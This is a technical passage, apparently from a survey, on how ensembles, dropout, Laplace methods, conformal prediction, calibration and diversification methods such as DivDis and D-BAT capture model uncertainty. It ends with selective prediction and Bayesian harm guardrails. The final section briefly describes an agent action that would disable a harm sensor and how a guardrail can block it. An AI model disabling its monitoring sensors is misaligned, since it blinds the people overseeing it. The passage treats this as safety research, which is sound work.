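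For the quadratic, ensemble members disagree because they start with different values of $w_1-w_2$, which gradient descent never changes. Every exact fit predicts $3-(w_1-w_2)$ at $x=2$, so if the initial weights are independent with variance $\alpha^2$, the ensemble's predictions have mean 3 and variance $2\alpha^2$. Young proves the general formula for linear models with more weights than examples. In a simulation with 60 weights and 20 examples, the measured variance was typically within 2% of the value the formula gives.

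The Bayesian posterior for the same quadratic had mean 3 and variance $2t^2$, so the ensemble reproduces it exactly when $\alpha=t$. But people choose $\alpha$ to make training work, whereas $t$ represents a belief about which curves are plausible. With $\alpha=0$, every member predicts 3, although quadratics through the two points can predict any number.

Real networks are not linear, and networks trained with the same recipe do differ. But their spread describes only the effective hypothesis set of that recipe, so it leaves out functions that a different architecture or optimiser would have found.

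### Training randomness and data randomness

A fresh sample from the same source would also have led to a different function. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate this data variability from the procedural variability that comes from training. Let $\hat h_D$ be the average prediction over all seeds for a data set $D$. The average of $m$ networks then has variance

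$$\operatorname{Var}_D(\hat h_D)+\frac1m\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{seed}}(h\mid D)\big].$$

A larger ensemble shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the quadratic's two measurements, $y_0$ and $y_1$, have noise with standard deviation 0.1. Averaged over seeds, the prediction at $x=2$ is $3y_1-2y_0$, so its variance is $(9+4)\times0.01=0.13$. Initial weights with $\alpha=0.1$ add 0.02 to the variance. Averaging five networks lowers the total from 0.15 to 0.134, but the variance among the five is only about 0.02, so using it for the error bar would miss most of the variation.

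Huang and colleagues remove the seed's contribution with one extra network instead of many. They train it from the same initial weights, but on labels equal to the average output of untrained networks, which is zero under a standard initialisation. Away from the data, its output is then the part due to the initial weights, which they subtract from the original network's prediction. In the quadratic, the run that started from $w_2=3$ predicted 6 and the extra run predicts 3, so subtracting gives the seed-free answer, 3. In one simulation with two inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was $7.0\times10^{-5}$ for a single network, $1.7\times10^{-5}$ for an ensemble of five and $0.9\times10^{-5}$ for the corrected network. The theory assumes very wide networks.

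The two sources of variation together still do not cover non-identifiability. If the true function is $x^2$, repeating the measurements at 0 and 1 removes the data variability, and a large ensemble removes the remaining variation, but the prediction settles on 3 where the true value is 4. Intervals built this way describe what the same training procedure would predict with other data. Huang and colleagues treat the remaining gap as negligible because wide networks can approximate any continuous function, but that helps only where there are data to determine which function is right.

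### Methods that stay near one solution

Five networks cost five times as much to train as one, so several methods get their variation from a single trained network.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and repeats the forecast, perhaps 30 times. Suppose two units each contribute 1 to the output, and dropout removes each with probability one half and doubles the ones it keeps. The output is 0, 2 or 4, with variance 2. At a dropout rate of 10%, with kept units divided by 0.9 instead of doubled, the variance is 0.22. The data affect this variance only through the trained weights, and it need not fall as examples accumulate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly objected that a dropout rate not tuned on the data cannot give a sensible approximation to a posterior.

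Huang and colleagues found that the dropout rate strongly affected the width of dropout intervals. In their simulations with 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, nominal 95% intervals from dropout contained the true value in 87 of 100 repetitions. Intervals from one of their own methods contained it in 95 and were about half as wide.

The other two methods approximate the posterior with a normal distribution over the weights. Variational inference adjusts the distribution's means and variances to bring it close to the posterior. A Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights and measures how sharply the penalised loss curves there. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the smaller the variance in that direction.

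Both can miss a fit that lies elsewhere. Take a model with one weight,

$$f_w(x)=w^2x+w\,(x^2-x),$$

and the usual points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The second point requires $w^2=1$. With $w=1$ the function is $x^2$, which predicts 4 at $x=2$, and with $w=-1$ it is $2x-x^2$, which predicts 0. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, a Laplace approximation around $w=1$ gives $4\pm0.3$. A normal distribution wide enough to include $-1$ would put much of its weight near $w=0$, where the model fits badly, so variational inference usually settles on one side too. Five training runs from random starts, equally likely to be positive or negative, find both solutions with probability $15/16$.

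Measurements on networks agree with this picture. Weights sampled around one solution gave much more similar predictions than separate runs in the experiments of Fort and colleagues. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, let small language models share the first part of training and then gave them the remaining text in different orders. If the shared part is a fraction $s$ of the run, the proportion of disagreement lost, compared with independent runs, is roughly

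$$0.857\,s^{0.445}.$$

Models that separated halfway lost about 63%. Ensembles that adapted one late-training checkpoint with small sets of extra weights (LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute) did worse still. Their members disagreed two to four times less than those of ensembles that continued training all the weights from the same checkpoint.

Local methods can still be useful, because many of the undetermined directions start at the trained solution, as in the earlier counts for the image network. A linearised method replaces the network near its trained weights $\hat w$ by

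$$f_{\hat w}(x)+J(x)\,(w-\hat w),$$

where $J(x)$ lists how the output responds to each weight. This model is linear in its weights, so a normal prior and normal noise give an exact normal posterior, and directions that the data leave free keep their prior variance. For the quadratic, which is already linear in its weights, the method recovers the full variance of $2t^2$. In the one-weight model it would still miss the solution at $-1$.

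Last-layer methods hold all the earlier layers fixed. da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026), in *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, do this because non-identifiable deep weights violate the conditions of standard statistical theory. They train the whole network, freeze everything before the output layer, and refit that layer by maximum likelihood. The frozen layers supply fixed features, so the usual formulas for confidence intervals apply.

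How much ignorance such an interval captures depends on the features. If the frozen units are $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ and $\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$, the point $(1,1)$ leaves the second unit's weight free, so the prediction at $x=2$ is uncertain. If training left only $\operatorname{relu}(x)$, the same point fixes its weight, and the method predicts 2 at $x=2$ with no uncertainty. This may matter little on inputs like the training data, where most of the uncertainty can be noise, which the output layer can learn.

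### Why disagreement can shrink as networks grow

Measured disagreement can collapse as networks grow, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width and the number of training examples. They measured disagreement by mutual information. It fell as the networks grew on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was low for large networks trained on few images, which are the networks the data constrain least. Dropout showed a similar pattern.

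Fellaji and Pennerath tested whether the estimates could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. With large networks and little data, detection was worse than guessing because the unfamiliar images produced less disagreement than the familiar ones. The same happened with small networks and a lot of data, and they offered no explanation.

One possible cause is averaging inside a wide network. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* demonstrates the averaging effect by sorting 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups of up to 12. As the groups grew, disagreement between them fell and detection of unfamiliar images got slightly worse. To look for hidden ensembles, the paper then took one wide MNIST network and trained ten masks, each of which kept a different part of the weights. The ten parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This suggests that the wide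 network contained an ensemble, but the training rewarded masks for being different, so it would tend to produce disagreement whether or not the original network had been averaging anything. The paper does not present the mechanism as proven.

It also cites a theory that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights. This doesn't hold in general. In the formula Huang and colleagues derive for that limit, the trained network is its initial function plus a correction that fits the data, and away from the data the initial function remains, as $w_1-w_2$ does in the quadratic. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies a case where width does remove the disagreement. Its models keep random hidden features and fit only the output weights, with little or no penalty. An infinite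 ensemble of them is the same function as a single infinitely wide model. So the effect of width depends partly on whether the recipe keeps the initial function, which is unrelated to how much the data determine.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic entropy, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose that four of five members are certain that a picture shows a cat, and the fifth gives a 1% probability that it shows a dog. The epistemic share of the total entropy is then 22%. Christensen and colleagues prove that, for two classes, this is the largest share that any five forecasts with the same total entropy can have. If nine of ten members are certain and the tenth gives the dog 1%, the share is 29%. In their experiments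 with image networks of 4 to 41 million parameters, the share fell to about 20% for the largest, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images improved.

This explains why the share is low once the average forecast is nearly certain, but not why the members agree. If five members were each certain but split three to two, the epistemic share would be 100%.

Perfect training can also make networks agree. Young trained eight small networks on many simulated versions of the problem with two regions and a hidden bit, now with labels in region 1 that match the bit 90% of the time. Data from region 0 contain no information about the bit, so the best forecast for region 1 is 50%, and every network learned it. As each network's own forecast came to include the uncertainty about the bit, their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty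 stayed at 0.368.

Ensembles of ordinary-sized networks can also show very little disagreement. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in networks that process graphs, such as maps of connected sensors. The members agreed even under distribution shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log-likelihood there by less than 3%.

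In language models the decline is slow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement by how much pooling the members' forecasts lowers the loss. For a pool of $S$ models with average loss $\bar L_S$, and a lowest possible loss of $E$,

$$\bar L_S-E=\underbrace{\big(\bar L_S-L_{\text{pool}}\big)}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{\big(L_{\text{pool}}-E\big)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The invisible part includes every error that the members share. In curves fitted to several families of models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the visible part by 17 to 37% and the invisible part by 32 to 53%. Ensembles of larger models therefore disagreed less, but the disagreement accounted for a larger share of their error. The exact share depends on $E$, which nobody knows exactly. In the one family where the amount of training text could be varied cleanly, more text hardly changed the disagreement after an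 early phase. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

### Repeated answers from one language model

Few people can afford to train several large language models, so a common substitute is to ask one model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. More samples give a better estimate of that model's distribution over answers, but no information about how an equally good model from another training run would answer.

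Repeated sampling measures how much one model's answers vary, which can differ from how much equally well-fitting models disagree. Suppose two models fit the training text equally well, but when asked for the birthplace of an obscure poet, one always answers Lyon and the other always answers Lille. Sampling finds no variation in either model. If they are asked to toss a coin, both might answer heads half the time and tails half the time, so sampling finds maximal variation between the two answers even though the models agree on the probabilities. The variation also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. A model that gives two one-word answers 60% and 40% of the time at the standard temperature gives them 69% and 31% of the time at half that temperature, and always gives the first one at zero.

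Sampling can still detect some ignorance. A model that has learned to hedge, like Young's networks, gives varied answers when it lacks the relevant fact. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this precise for a calibrated model, whose average entropy is

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{randomness in the text}}+\underbrace{I(Y;X\mid q_X)}_{\text{information the model misses}},$$

where $X$ is the context, $Y$ the next token and $q_X$ the model's forecast. The second term includes errors that a whole ensemble would share. But a single entropy value does not reveal how much comes from each term.

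They also compared the two signals directly, using the entropy of the next-token prediction instead of sampled answers. To estimate how much a model was missing in each context, they measured its divergence from a fixed reference model, usually a much larger one. Among the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members ranked contexts by this divergence better than a single model's entropy or a probe trained on its internal activations. The divergence doesn't capture gaps that the reference model shares with the smaller models, and agreement on single tokens may not carry over to whole answers. Xia and Bouganis found the opposite for images, but their task was to detect unfamiliar inputs, where randomness in the outcome matters less.

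### Sets and plausibilities instead of averages

An ensemble's forecasts can also be treated as a set of distributions. For learners that keep such sets, Shaker and Hüllermeier describe a measure that takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric, and the difference as epistemic. If two members give rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the set includes everything in between, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. Mutual information for the same two members is 0.15 bits. Because mutual information averages over members, adding a third at 0.7 lowers it to 0.10 bits, but the set measure is unchanged. Adding a member never lowers the set measure, though the measure still depends only on functions that the training runs returned.

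Possibility theory goes further. It gives each candidate a plausibility between 0 and 1, and only the highest has to equal 1. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, define the plausibility of a forecast as that of the most plausible parameters that produce it:

$$g_x(p)=\sup\{\,g(w): f_w(x)=p\,\}.$$

Redundant parameters have no effect here, because a thousand parameter settings that produce the same function count no more than one. For the quadratic with no prior preference, every prediction at $x=2$ has plausibility 1, which matches the version space result.

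To make the method practical, Ni and colleagues assume that the network can fit anything, and train a single network to approximate the plausibilities at the training inputs. Taken literally, that assumption makes every forecast at a new input fully plausible, so any narrower answer must come from how the trained network generalises. They report results as good as or better than those of similar single-network methods on several benchmarks, but such benchmarks cannot show that the network's plausibilities at new inputs match the definition.

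### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee without any assumption about the hypothesis set. In its simplest form, set aside $n$ examples that played no part in training and record the network's error $|y_i-f(x_i)|$ on each. Sort the errors and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For a new input, report the interval $f(x)\pm q$. Then

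$$P\big(|y-f(x)|\le q\big)\ge1-\alpha.$$

The condition is exchangeability, meaning that the $n$ examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the errors, so it is one of the 90 smallest with probability 90%. The argument does not depend on how $f$ was obtained, so it holds for a bad network as well as a good one.

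The interval's width depends on which function makes the predictions. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true function is $x^2$ without noise, and $n$ is large. The 90% interval has half-width 0 for the function $x^2$, about 0.25 for the straight line $x$, and 0.81 for the constant 0. All three intervals have at least 90% coverage.

Coverage is also an average over inputs. The straight line's error is $x-x^2$, which exceeds the half-width of 0.2475 only between $x=0.45$ and $x=0.55$. The "90%" interval therefore always misses the truth for patients whose measurements fall in this range and always contains it for other patients. The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well. With 99 calibration examples and continuous errors, the standard deviation of the actual coverage across sets is about 3 percentage points.

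The coverage guarantee no longer holds outside the support of the calibration data, because a new input there is not exchangeable with the calibration inputs. The functions $\operatorname{relu}(x)+c\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$ all equal $x$ between 0 and 1, so they have the same errors there and the same interval half-width of 0.25. At $x=2$, the intervals are centred on $2+c$. The interval is $2\pm0.25$ for a network with $c=0$ and $5\pm0.25$ for one with $c=3$, and no calibration example between 0 and 1 could have distinguished the two networks.

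### What calibration tests can reveal

A calibration test groups forecasts on held-out data by their confidence and compares that confidence with the share that were right. If forecasts of 90% are right only 70% of the time, the network is overconfident. Temperature scaling often corrects this by dividing the network's scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, which raises or lowers the confidence of all the forecasts together.

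Passing the calibration test does not show that forecasts are useful. Ovadia and colleagues point out that always forecasting the overall frequency of each class gives perfect calibration but no information about individual cases. If half of all patients have a disease, a forecast of 50% for everyone passes, even if a blood test could separate the sick from the healthy without error. Forecasts based on the blood test would score much better if each forecast were scored by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

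A forecast can also be calibrated but lack information that other data could provide. Young's networks, which forecast 50% in region 1, are right half the time over many versions of the problem. They pass every calibration check, and no rescaling can improve them, but observations from region 1 would soon allow much better forecasts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 45 public language models. Recalibrating the models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%, so they were already close to calibrated, but models of the same size still disagreed with each other.

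Calibration also does not carry over to new kinds of input. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles and dropout tended to do better. Labelled examples from the new source would reveal such a failure, and enough of them would allow recalibration. Without them, calibration can be scored only on the old source, so two networks that agree there get the same score even if they give opposite forecasts on the new one.

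## Finding fitting functions that disagree and acting on the disagreement

If two networks make the same predictions on data from the old source, its labels can't distinguish them, but comparing their predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new source can reveal that they disagree. Ordinary ensembles often miss such disagreement because all their members learn the same easy feature, so several methods search for disagreement deliberately.

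### Training networks to disagree

Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background both fit perfectly, and they give different labels to a cow in the desert. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this example to motivate a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several output heads, which are separate classifiers on shared features. Every head learns the labelled photographs, while a penalty discourages related answers on unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the network. Training minimises

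$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the heads' loss on the labelled data, the second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, and the third keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix.

Rewarding disagreement directly would be simpler, but a head could then give the opposite of the background classifier's answer on every unlabelled photograph while still relying only on the background. Penalising mutual information discourages this, because each head's answer could be predicted from the other's.

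Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every training waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, the better of DivDis's two heads was 82.4% accurate, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using extra labels to pick the better ensemble member raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

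In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train separate networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, penalises the second network for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty is $-\log$ of the probability that labels drawn from the two forecasts differ. If both networks give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.20.

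The table compares the percentage accuracy of ordinary training with that of the better of two D-BAT networks. In the first two tests, each training image joins a handwritten digit to a second picture, and either half is enough to predict the label. In the test images, only the second picture predicts the label. The third test is tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training labels.

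| Test | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test source | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

Gains were large when an easy feature had hidden a useful one, but on photographs of household and office objects, D-BAT raised a single network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

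Neither method needs to know which feature is misleading, but both need unlabelled inputs for which the features predict different labels. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) instead compare networks by their input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input value. For each training example, they penalise pairs of networks whose gradients point in similar directions.

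In the two-thermometer example, the weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ both fit the data, and their gradients are perpendicular, so the penalty is zero. But the two functions still make the same predictions if the thermometers agree on every input the model will receive. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty on gradients that point away from the kinds of variation found in natural inputs. They learn those kinds of variation from unlabelled data.

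They tested this on images made of four tiles, each of which predicted the training label perfectly. In each of four tests, only one tile still predicted it. An ordinary network used only the handwritten-digit tile, so its accuracy was 99.8% in one test and about 50% in the others. With the gradient penalty alone, many networks relied on one or a few pixels, and choosing the best of 1,024 networks for each test gave an average accuracy of 71.9%. With both penalties, choosing from only eight networks gave 76.2%, and further training on the parts of the image that each network used most raised this to 84.8%. Training directly on each test's own kind of data gave 85.5%. The results that involve choosing a network assume someone already knows which one to choose for each test.

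Repulsive ensembles add a term that pushes members apart when they become too similar. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists versions that compare weights, internal features, input gradients or predictions. Comparing weights can mislead because symmetry lets networks with very different weights compute the same function.

Repulsion also has a different purpose from D-BAT. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary ensembles are not guaranteed to sample the Bayesian posterior, and repulsion is meant to bring them closer to it. For the quadratic, successful repulsion would make the variance of the predictions at $x=2$ match the posterior variance of $2t^2$, whereas maximising disagreement alone would push the predictions apart without limit.

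Searching for alternatives can also expose unstable explanations. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search on METABRIC, a breast cancer data set. The search found three accurate networks whose lists of important genes did not overlap with those from ten ordinary training runs. Someone who compared only the ten runs could have mistaken their shared genes for a finding about the disease.

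### Disagreement from absurd functions

A search can always find functions that fit the data but disagree elsewhere if the hypothesis set is large enough. For example, the quadratics through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with $w_2=1000$ and $w_2=-1000$ differ by 4,000 at $x=2$, but few people would take either seriously. Such a pair proves that the data do not determine the prediction, but it does not show how plausible the two answers are.

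A varied collection of fits also may not contain a good one. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that for $n$ unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be $2n-1$ labellings that pairwise agree on at most half the inputs and are all no better than chance. For example, given four photographs of cats, there are seven ways to label two or all four of them "dog". Any two of these labellings agree on at most two photographs, and none is right about more than two. A flexible network can fit the training data perfectly and still produce any of these labellings.

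The success of DivDis and D-BAT therefore depends on which functions the network already tends to learn. When Benoit and colleagues replaced the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best, accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Searching for more than two functions brought no meaningful improvement.

Accuracy also depends on the unlabelled data. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input, so it works best when the misleading feature always points to the wrong label there. DivDis rewards unrelated answers, so it works best when the misleading feature is right half the time. Away from these conditions, accuracy dropped by up to 30 points. In one D-BAT experiment with the same labelled training data, switching to a different set of unlabelled images lowered a simple fully connected network's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.4% and raised a ResNet18's from 56.7% to 77.0%.

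### Choosing data that decide between fits

Labels can settle what the search leaves open, but some labels are much more informative than others. The quadratics that fit the two points are $x+w_2(x^2-x)$, so changing $w_2$ by a small amount changes the prediction at $x$ by $x^2-x$ times that amount. If a measurement has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the information it gives about $w_2$ is

$$\frac{(x^2-x)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

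The numerator is $4$ at $x=2$ and $\tfrac1{16}$ at $x=\tfrac12$, so with equal noise, one measurement at 2 is as informative as 64 at $\tfrac12$. Measurements at 0 or 1 add no information, however many there are. With a prior scale of $t=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one measurement at $\tfrac12$ lowers the variance of the prediction at 2 from 2 to 0.48, while one measurement at 2 instead lowers it to 0.01.

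By this formula, $x=3$ is better still, with a numerator of 36, but that advantage depends on the true function being quadratic. If cubics are also possible, the fits are $x+(x^2-x)(a+bx)$. A measurement at 3 determines $a+3b$, but the prediction at 2 depends on $a+2b$, which remains undetermined. When the hypothesis set is in doubt, it is safer to measure at the input where the prediction will matter.

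Choosing inputs on which candidates disagree is an old idea. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces it to query by committee, a 1990s method that selects inputs for labeling where members of the version space differ, and to later Bayesian methods that score the expected disagreement. The paper looks for the cheapest intervention (a deliberate change to the system) on which two equally good models disagree.

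Warming only one of the two thermometers is such an intervention. Suppose predictions must differ by 0.5 before an experimenter can tell them apart. Raising the first reading by 0.5 separates the weights $(1,1)$ from $(2,0)$, because their predictions rise by 0.5 and 1, respectively. A rise of 0.125 is enough to separate $(1,1)$ from $(5,-3)$.

DivDis uses the same principle to choose a head. It selects the inputs on which the heads differ most, has them labeled, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. On the bird photographs, DivDis with four labels from the new source did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough. DivDis can only choose among the functions that training found, so if every head relies on the wrong feature, it keeps the least bad one.

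Some assumptions reduce the need for new labels. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) considers functions that use only a few of the available inputs. With enough examples, every such function that fits perfectly has low error in a new setting if the inputs that it and the true function use, taken together, have the same joint distribution there as in training. The condition must cover both functions' inputs. Suppose the true label is $x_1$, and $x_2$ was 0 throughout training. The rule "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1" also fits perfectly, but it is wrong whenever $x_2=1$, so a single labelled example with $x_2=1$ would eliminate it.

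### Predicting only when every fit agrees

Someone who must act before such labels arrive can decline to predict where the fits disagree. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this rule in 2010 as a form of selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain. The learner predicts only if every function in the version space gives the same label. If the assumptions of version space learning hold, the version space contains the true function, so every unanimous prediction is correct.

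The rule is useful for simple hypothesis sets. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a measurement exceeds an unknown threshold. If the highest measurement among healthy patients was 4 and the lowest among ill patients was 5, the learner abstains only between 4 and 5. With 99 examples drawn uniformly at random from the range of possible measurements, this gap covers about 2% of the range on average.

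The rule can be useless when the set of functions is flexible. If the set contains all quadratics through the two points, they agree only at 0 and 1, so the rule predicts only there. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) notes that El-Yaniv and Wiener identified cases in which their own method never predicts.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that how often a learner has to abstain depends on the star number of its hypothesis set. This is the size of the largest set of inputs where, starting from one function in the hypothesis set, switching to another can change the label of any single input and leave the rest unchanged. For thresholds it is 2, because moving the threshold can change the label of the nearest input on either side, but reaching a third input also changes the label of one of those two. A ReLU network with spare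 units can add a separate narrow bump at each input, so its star number grows with the number of bumps it can make.

"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning applies the same standard to a stream of examples. The learner must either predict correctly or answer "I don't know", after which it sees the true label, and it aims to answer "I don't know" as rarely as possible. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes how demanding this can be. Suppose exactly one of the $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no features has a positive label. In the worst case, the learner is unsure until it has seen $2^n-1$ examples, which is more than a million for $n=20$. A learner that always guessed "negative" would make one mistake and then know the answer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) mentions a relaxed version of KWIK that allows a fixed number of mistakes. Allowing one mistake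 in this example would remove the need to abstain.

Another remedy is to restrict the hypothesis set. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, limits how quickly a classifier's scores can change. The method first turns each image into a list of numbers with a fixed network. It then considers every classifier on those lists whose margin, the score of one label minus the best competing score, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If a labelled example has a margin of at least $m$, every allowed classifier gives the same label to all images closer than

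$$\frac{m}{L}.$$

With $m=2$ and $L=4$, this radius is 0.5. Doubling $L$ halves it, and with no limit on $L$ the guarantee covers only the labelled examples. The limit rules out the tall, narrow bumps that would otherwise prevent the fitting functions from all agreeing anywhere else.

The same formula helps choose which images to label. Khosravani picks them one at a time, each time choosing the image whose radius covers the most uncovered images. This covers at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would cover. In tests on two image collections, small numbers of labels certified a non-trivial share of the remaining images. However, the certificate guarantees only that the allowed classifiers agree. It guarantees a correct prediction only if the true labels also obey the limit, and nothing ensures that they do, because $L$ comes from the trained classifier.

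Language models need a softer rule because they can express the same answer in many ways. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines $k$ models by drawing a text $y$ from a randomly chosen one and accepting it with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

With three models and $s=2$, the procedure always accepts a text that has the same probability under all three, even if the text is harmful. It accepts a text 75% of the time if two models give it equal probability and the third gives it none, and never if only one model could produce it. After $R$ rejections it abstains. The guarantee is relative to the risk of the $s$ safest models, so it offers no protection if fewer than $s$ are safe.

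Abstaining is also safe only where doing nothing is safe, and a car on a motorway has to keep steering. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the learner ask a mentor instead. They prove that in general any such learner must either keep asking constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense, the learner can match it ever more closely while the rate of questions falls to zero. As with unanimity, the improvement comes from restricting what the learner considers possible. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes an agent that asks in unfamiliar situations, performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually becomes self-sufficient.

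### Guarding against the worst plausible hypothesis

If acting requires unanimity, a single dissenting function can block an action, however implausible that function is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, let a hypothesis block an action only if it has enough posterior weight. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data, one of which is true. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right about a danger, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is never lower than the true probability.

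Let each theory $\tau$ give a probability of harm for an action $x$. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Call the kept set $T_\alpha$. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has prior probability $P(\tau^*)>0$ and $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all actions,

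$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in T_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau).$$

The proof tracks the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, which starts at $1/P(\tau^*)$ and does not rise on average as data arrive. The probability that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's weight always stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which exceeds $\alpha$. Because the weights sum to 1, this is enough to keep the truth in $T_\alpha$.

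Suppose that four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and give an action harm probabilities of 1%, 2%, 30% and 90%. The average forecast of harm is 5.4%. The bound depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First two | 2% |
| 0.05 | First three | 30% |
| 0.01 | All four | 90% |

The bound at $\alpha=0.1$ is lower than the average, so a large $\alpha$ can be less cautious than ordinary Bayesian averaging. But a small $\alpha$ can lead the guardrail to reject almost every action. Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the rewards. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. Each of the 1,024 possible lists had equal prior weight, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.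 The guardrail rejected nearly all actions when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent.

The permitted risk per action also matters. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk of an explosion, the risk of at least one explosion during the game is 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities therefore allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%.

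Worst-case reasoning is especially relevant when theories are non-identifiable, because data cannot change their relative weights. As an example, Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that a sensor recorded it. While the sensor works, the theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both are likely to remain in $T_\alpha$, so the guardrail can still reject an action that would disable the sensor.

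The guarantee fails if the list omits the true function. Suppose that an outcome above 3 at $x=2$ is harmful, and that the list contains the quadratics with $w_2=-1$ and $w_2=0$, which predict 0 and 2. Both predict a safe outcome, but if the true value of $w_2$ is 1, the outcome is 4. Adding every quadratic would include the true one, but also many others that predict harm. A rule that used them all would then reject the action until someone measured at a point other than 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with estimating the posterior and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory efficiently.

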